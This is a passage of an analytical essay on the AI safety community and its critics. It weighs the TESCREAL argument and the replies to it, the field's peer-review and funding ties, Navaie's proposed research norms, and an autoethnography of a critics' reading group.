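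In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected less flattering reasons why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. The effect is visible in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, where language researchers complained that newcomers from the safety community kept rediscovering methods that others had already published.

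Mainstream peer review is a weaker standard than critics sometimes imply. Machine-learning researchers of every kind release papers before peer review, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. A fair comparison would measure the forums against this flawed system, and on some questions a detailed forum discussion may catch more mistakes.

The podcast notes for *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". The replies show part of this spiral. Someone who expects superhuman AI in two years has little reason to spend six months on peer review, even though that expectation is one of the claims that most need review. But if the expectation is correct, waiting would be a serious mistake.

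Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has paid out more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer disclosed the connection, and the funder evidently tolerates criticism. But Transformer still has ties to this network, so it can't provide a fully independent assessment of it.

Ahmed and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. Their study appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were proving hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative or too general about the community. The contributors then reviewed one another's work in a process Metcalf called "supportive," though the editors also asked for the earlier reviews. Metcalf thought the mainstream venues had been protecting themselves from criticism, and he may be right.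 Even so, the critics had responded to rejection by creating a friendlier system of review, much as AI safety researchers had done.

### The TESCREAL argument

The same issue included a broader attack by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent ten years in the communities they now criticise. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space and transform it. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics subtitled "New Names, Old Ideas".

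In outline, Gebru and Torres argue as follows:

1. British and American eugenicists of the twentieth century wanted to improve humanity, and ranked people by race, class and disability in order to do it.
2. Transhumanists kept the aim of improving humanity but replaced state-controlled breeding with technology that individuals could choose.
3. The other movements grew up around transhumanism and shared its members, its values and its hope of a technological utopia.
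4. People from these movements founded or inspired the leading companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).
5. Eugenic attitudes therefore survive in the effort to build AGI, whose products harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability.

They recommend building AI for particular tasks instead. Burrell gave the example of a system that only diagnoses disease, which engineers can test against a clear standard.

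#### The history

Good evidence supports Gebru and Torres's account of the early links. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The later groups' own records show that they shared many members. DeepMind's founders had connections to those groups.

Torres goes further. They told Hendrix that profit explained at most half of the race to build AGI, and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI today. This overstates the ideologies' influence. The researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 already hoped to simulate every aspect of intelligence, more than thirty years before *Extropy* appeared. The fear of losing control is also older than the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of a catastrophe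 in which machines came to dominate people. The communities probably helped particular companies start when they did, but other people could have had the same ambition.

#### From ancestry to attitudes

The weakest part of the argument is the inference from a movement's origins to its members' current beliefs. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed regression and correlation, were committed eugenicists. Gebru, Torres and others who study bias in AI can use those methods without sharing their inventors' aims, because the mathematics does not depend on ranking human beings.

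An idea's origins matter more when the idea still relies on its predecessors' premises. Bostrom's old passage about "dysgenic pressures" relies on a eugenic premise. A critic can object to the passage directly, and would have just as much reason to if Huxley had never joined a eugenics society. Bostrom's arguments about superhuman machines don't rely on eugenic premises.

The evidence about harm has a similar gap. Ahmed's examples of discriminatory AI were hiring software that had learned from the CVs of white men and face recognition that led police to arrest the wrong person. These harms are serious, but they come from specialised tools that people without transhumanist beliefs could also have built. A better test of the argument would compare the products of companies with and without ties to the TESCREAL movements. If both discriminate equally, the cause is probably the data, the customers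 or society at large.

#### Replies and what survives them

Replying from inside the community, Brennan agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they no longer notice. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives, but both believe that human minds aren't unique, that AI will transform the world soon, and that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would puzzle a medieval peasant more than their quarrels would. A name for the shared assumptions can help an outsider follow the argument.

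Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted all seven. By the same arithmetic as in the Linda problem, if 70 percent of a community held each view, and the views were independent, only about 8 percent (0.7⁷) would hold all seven. The views are certainly not independent, so the true share would be higher, but surveys by the IEET and LessWrong found many people who accepted some of these ideas and not others.

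Gebru and Torres can answer that their paper's claim is about what drives the race to AGI. Globaia makes this point in its summary of the paper's definitions, and notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds every view. A few founders and donors could drive a race whatever the average member thinks. That defence works for the claim about the companies' origins, but it doesn't support DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* in describing the attitudes as widespread in the movement.

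Brennan also thinks Torres finds sinister meaning in things that every social movement does, such as advising governments, raising money, cultivating influential people and teaching members how to talk to journalists. This is fair, although a voter may still want to know which movement is paying for the advice. Metcalf said that organisations linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and lawmakers who heard from those fellows may have had less time for other people's concerns.

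Brennan is wrong on another point. Torres accuses longtermists of sacrificing people alive today for the sake of people who may never exist. Brennan replies that the two sides actually disagree about facts, since someone who thinks AI might kill everyone in 30 years will worry about AI and someone who doesn't will worry about climate change, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." But the same essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction, and says that a longtermist who took it seriously might consider banning aeroplanes, while other people should just care a bit more about the climate. The facts are the same in both cases. For the eight billion people now alive, a risk of that size means an expected loss of eight million lives. Adding a trillion possible future people brings the total to more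 than a billion, so the choice of whether to count them changes the expected loss more than a hundredfold.

Longtermism matters much less if the risk from AI is large. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone now living doesn't need to care about the year 3000 to want something done. The dispute over longtermism therefore matters when deciding how to respond to small risks, but it has almost no bearing on whether the risk from AI is small.

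Burrell and Metcalf declined to have that argument. Burrell said they did not want to debate one grand vision against another, and Metcalf said of the TESCREAL vision, "It's so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong." This is boundary-work, like Yudkowsky's dismissal of people who expected a Singularity through magic. People can't answer every strange idea, and Metcalf's preference for practical problems is reasonable. But refusing to discuss whether advanced AI is dangerous doesn't help readers who want to know.

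The parts of the TESCREAL argument that survive criticism are a useful history of who influenced whom and good reasons to examine particular statements about intelligence and human worth. The reply is still right that neither the history nor the statements can refute the technical case for danger. That case has to be tested separately, and outsiders need some way to test it.

### Norms that would let outsiders check the work

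In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes rules that would let reviewers, funders and affected communities inspect and contest the field's claims. The rules draw on safety engineering, open science, the philosophy of science and risk analysis. While ordinary AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, safety researchers often need to show that it won't do something, even when an adversary provokes it. A high average score doesn't prove this, because a model that behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests may still fail disastrously in the rest.

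Navaie's code has eight principles. Researchers should publish their plans, data and programs, and report failures along with successes. They should make claims no stronger than the evidence, and arrange for at least one independent team to try to break any major result. The other principles call for maintaining shared data, routinely subjecting work to hostile review, keeping a running record of what remains uncertain, and clearly separating conjecture from fact. Reviewers would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. Authors could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details, but would have to list what they withheld and explain why.

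To see how far current work falls short, Navaie scored ten alignment papers:

| Practice | Papers that showed it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Serious discussion of limits or remaining risk | 9 | 60–98% |
| Worst-case or adversarial testing | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 | 0–28% |

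Given the interval in the last row, verification could be fairly rare rather than absent. If 28 percent of all alignment papers included verification, a random sample of ten would contain no such papers about 4 percent of the time. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common.

The measure is partly unfair because it counted a paper as verified only if the paper cited an independent replication, audit or attack on its own central claim. Other teams usually replicate a result after publication, so even a paper that many people later confirmed would score zero. Navaie also scored every paper alone and included none from mainstream machine learning, which might have scored just as badly. A larger study with a second scorer is under way. It would be more informative if it also searched for later replications.

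The code would have helped in some of the disputes between insiders and outsiders. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts of his AI-box experiments secret, for example, and under Navaie's rules he would have had to justify the secrecy and let someone independent examine or repeat the experiments. The rules are less useful for forecasts about machines that don't exist, because no one can replicate them. They could also favour established laboratories, since a lone critic with a good idea may not be able to pay a second team to challenge it. And an "independent" team that shares the first team's funder, friends and assumptions may repeat its mistakes. Navaie recognises that nobody wants to be the first to accept such burdens, and suggests ways institutions could encourage adoption.

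### A reading group of critics

Critics of AI also form communities, and *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes one from the inside using autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, three graduate students, recorded 16 hours of conversation over six months, separately looked for themes in the notes, and turned the results into three stories.

Two of the students' stories are about feeling out of place. In a data science course, an assignment required them to discard unusual patients from a set of medical records, and they realised that they would have been among those discarded. Later, when they asked whether research on computer vision served military surveillance, senior colleagues were kind but warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their field. The students worried that colleagues would think them naive. They use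 the term "testimony abstraction" for the way people lose credibility when others judge them not technical enough or too emotional.

The third story takes place in a reading group at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, which met to discuss Gebru and Torres's paper. Scholars came from computer science, education, sociology, communication and the study of science and technology. People spoke slowly, explained their assumptions and felt free to criticise the values behind AI research. The contrast with computer science was so strong for the three students that they began comparing their experiences on the walk back, a conversation that eventually led to their own paper.

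Raman and colleagues say that the group dissected the argument, so its members may have disagreed about parts of it. But the students introduce Gebru and Torres's work as a paper "describing the eugenic ideologies underlying modern AI", as if the main claim were settled. Gebru and Torres had the kind of standing in the group that Yudkowsky had on SL4. The students' relief also resembles what members found on SL4, where they could discuss superintelligence without first having to defend the subject. Ahmed heard much the same from people in effective altruism.

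The students draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people in marginalised positions can see things about power that others miss. Their story about the medical records is a good example, because someone the procedure would delete has a particular reason to notice. But noticing a problem is a different skill from explaining its cause. Being left out of a dataset gives someone no special knowledge of whether Julian Huxley's views influenced the founders of DeepMind.

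Like MacFarlane's informants, the people in this account chose to be there, and here the three researchers were also the subjects. None of the other participants gives their version of the meeting. An account from someone who came to the reading group thinking that Gebru and Torres were wrong would be especially useful, but the paper doesn't mention anyone who did.
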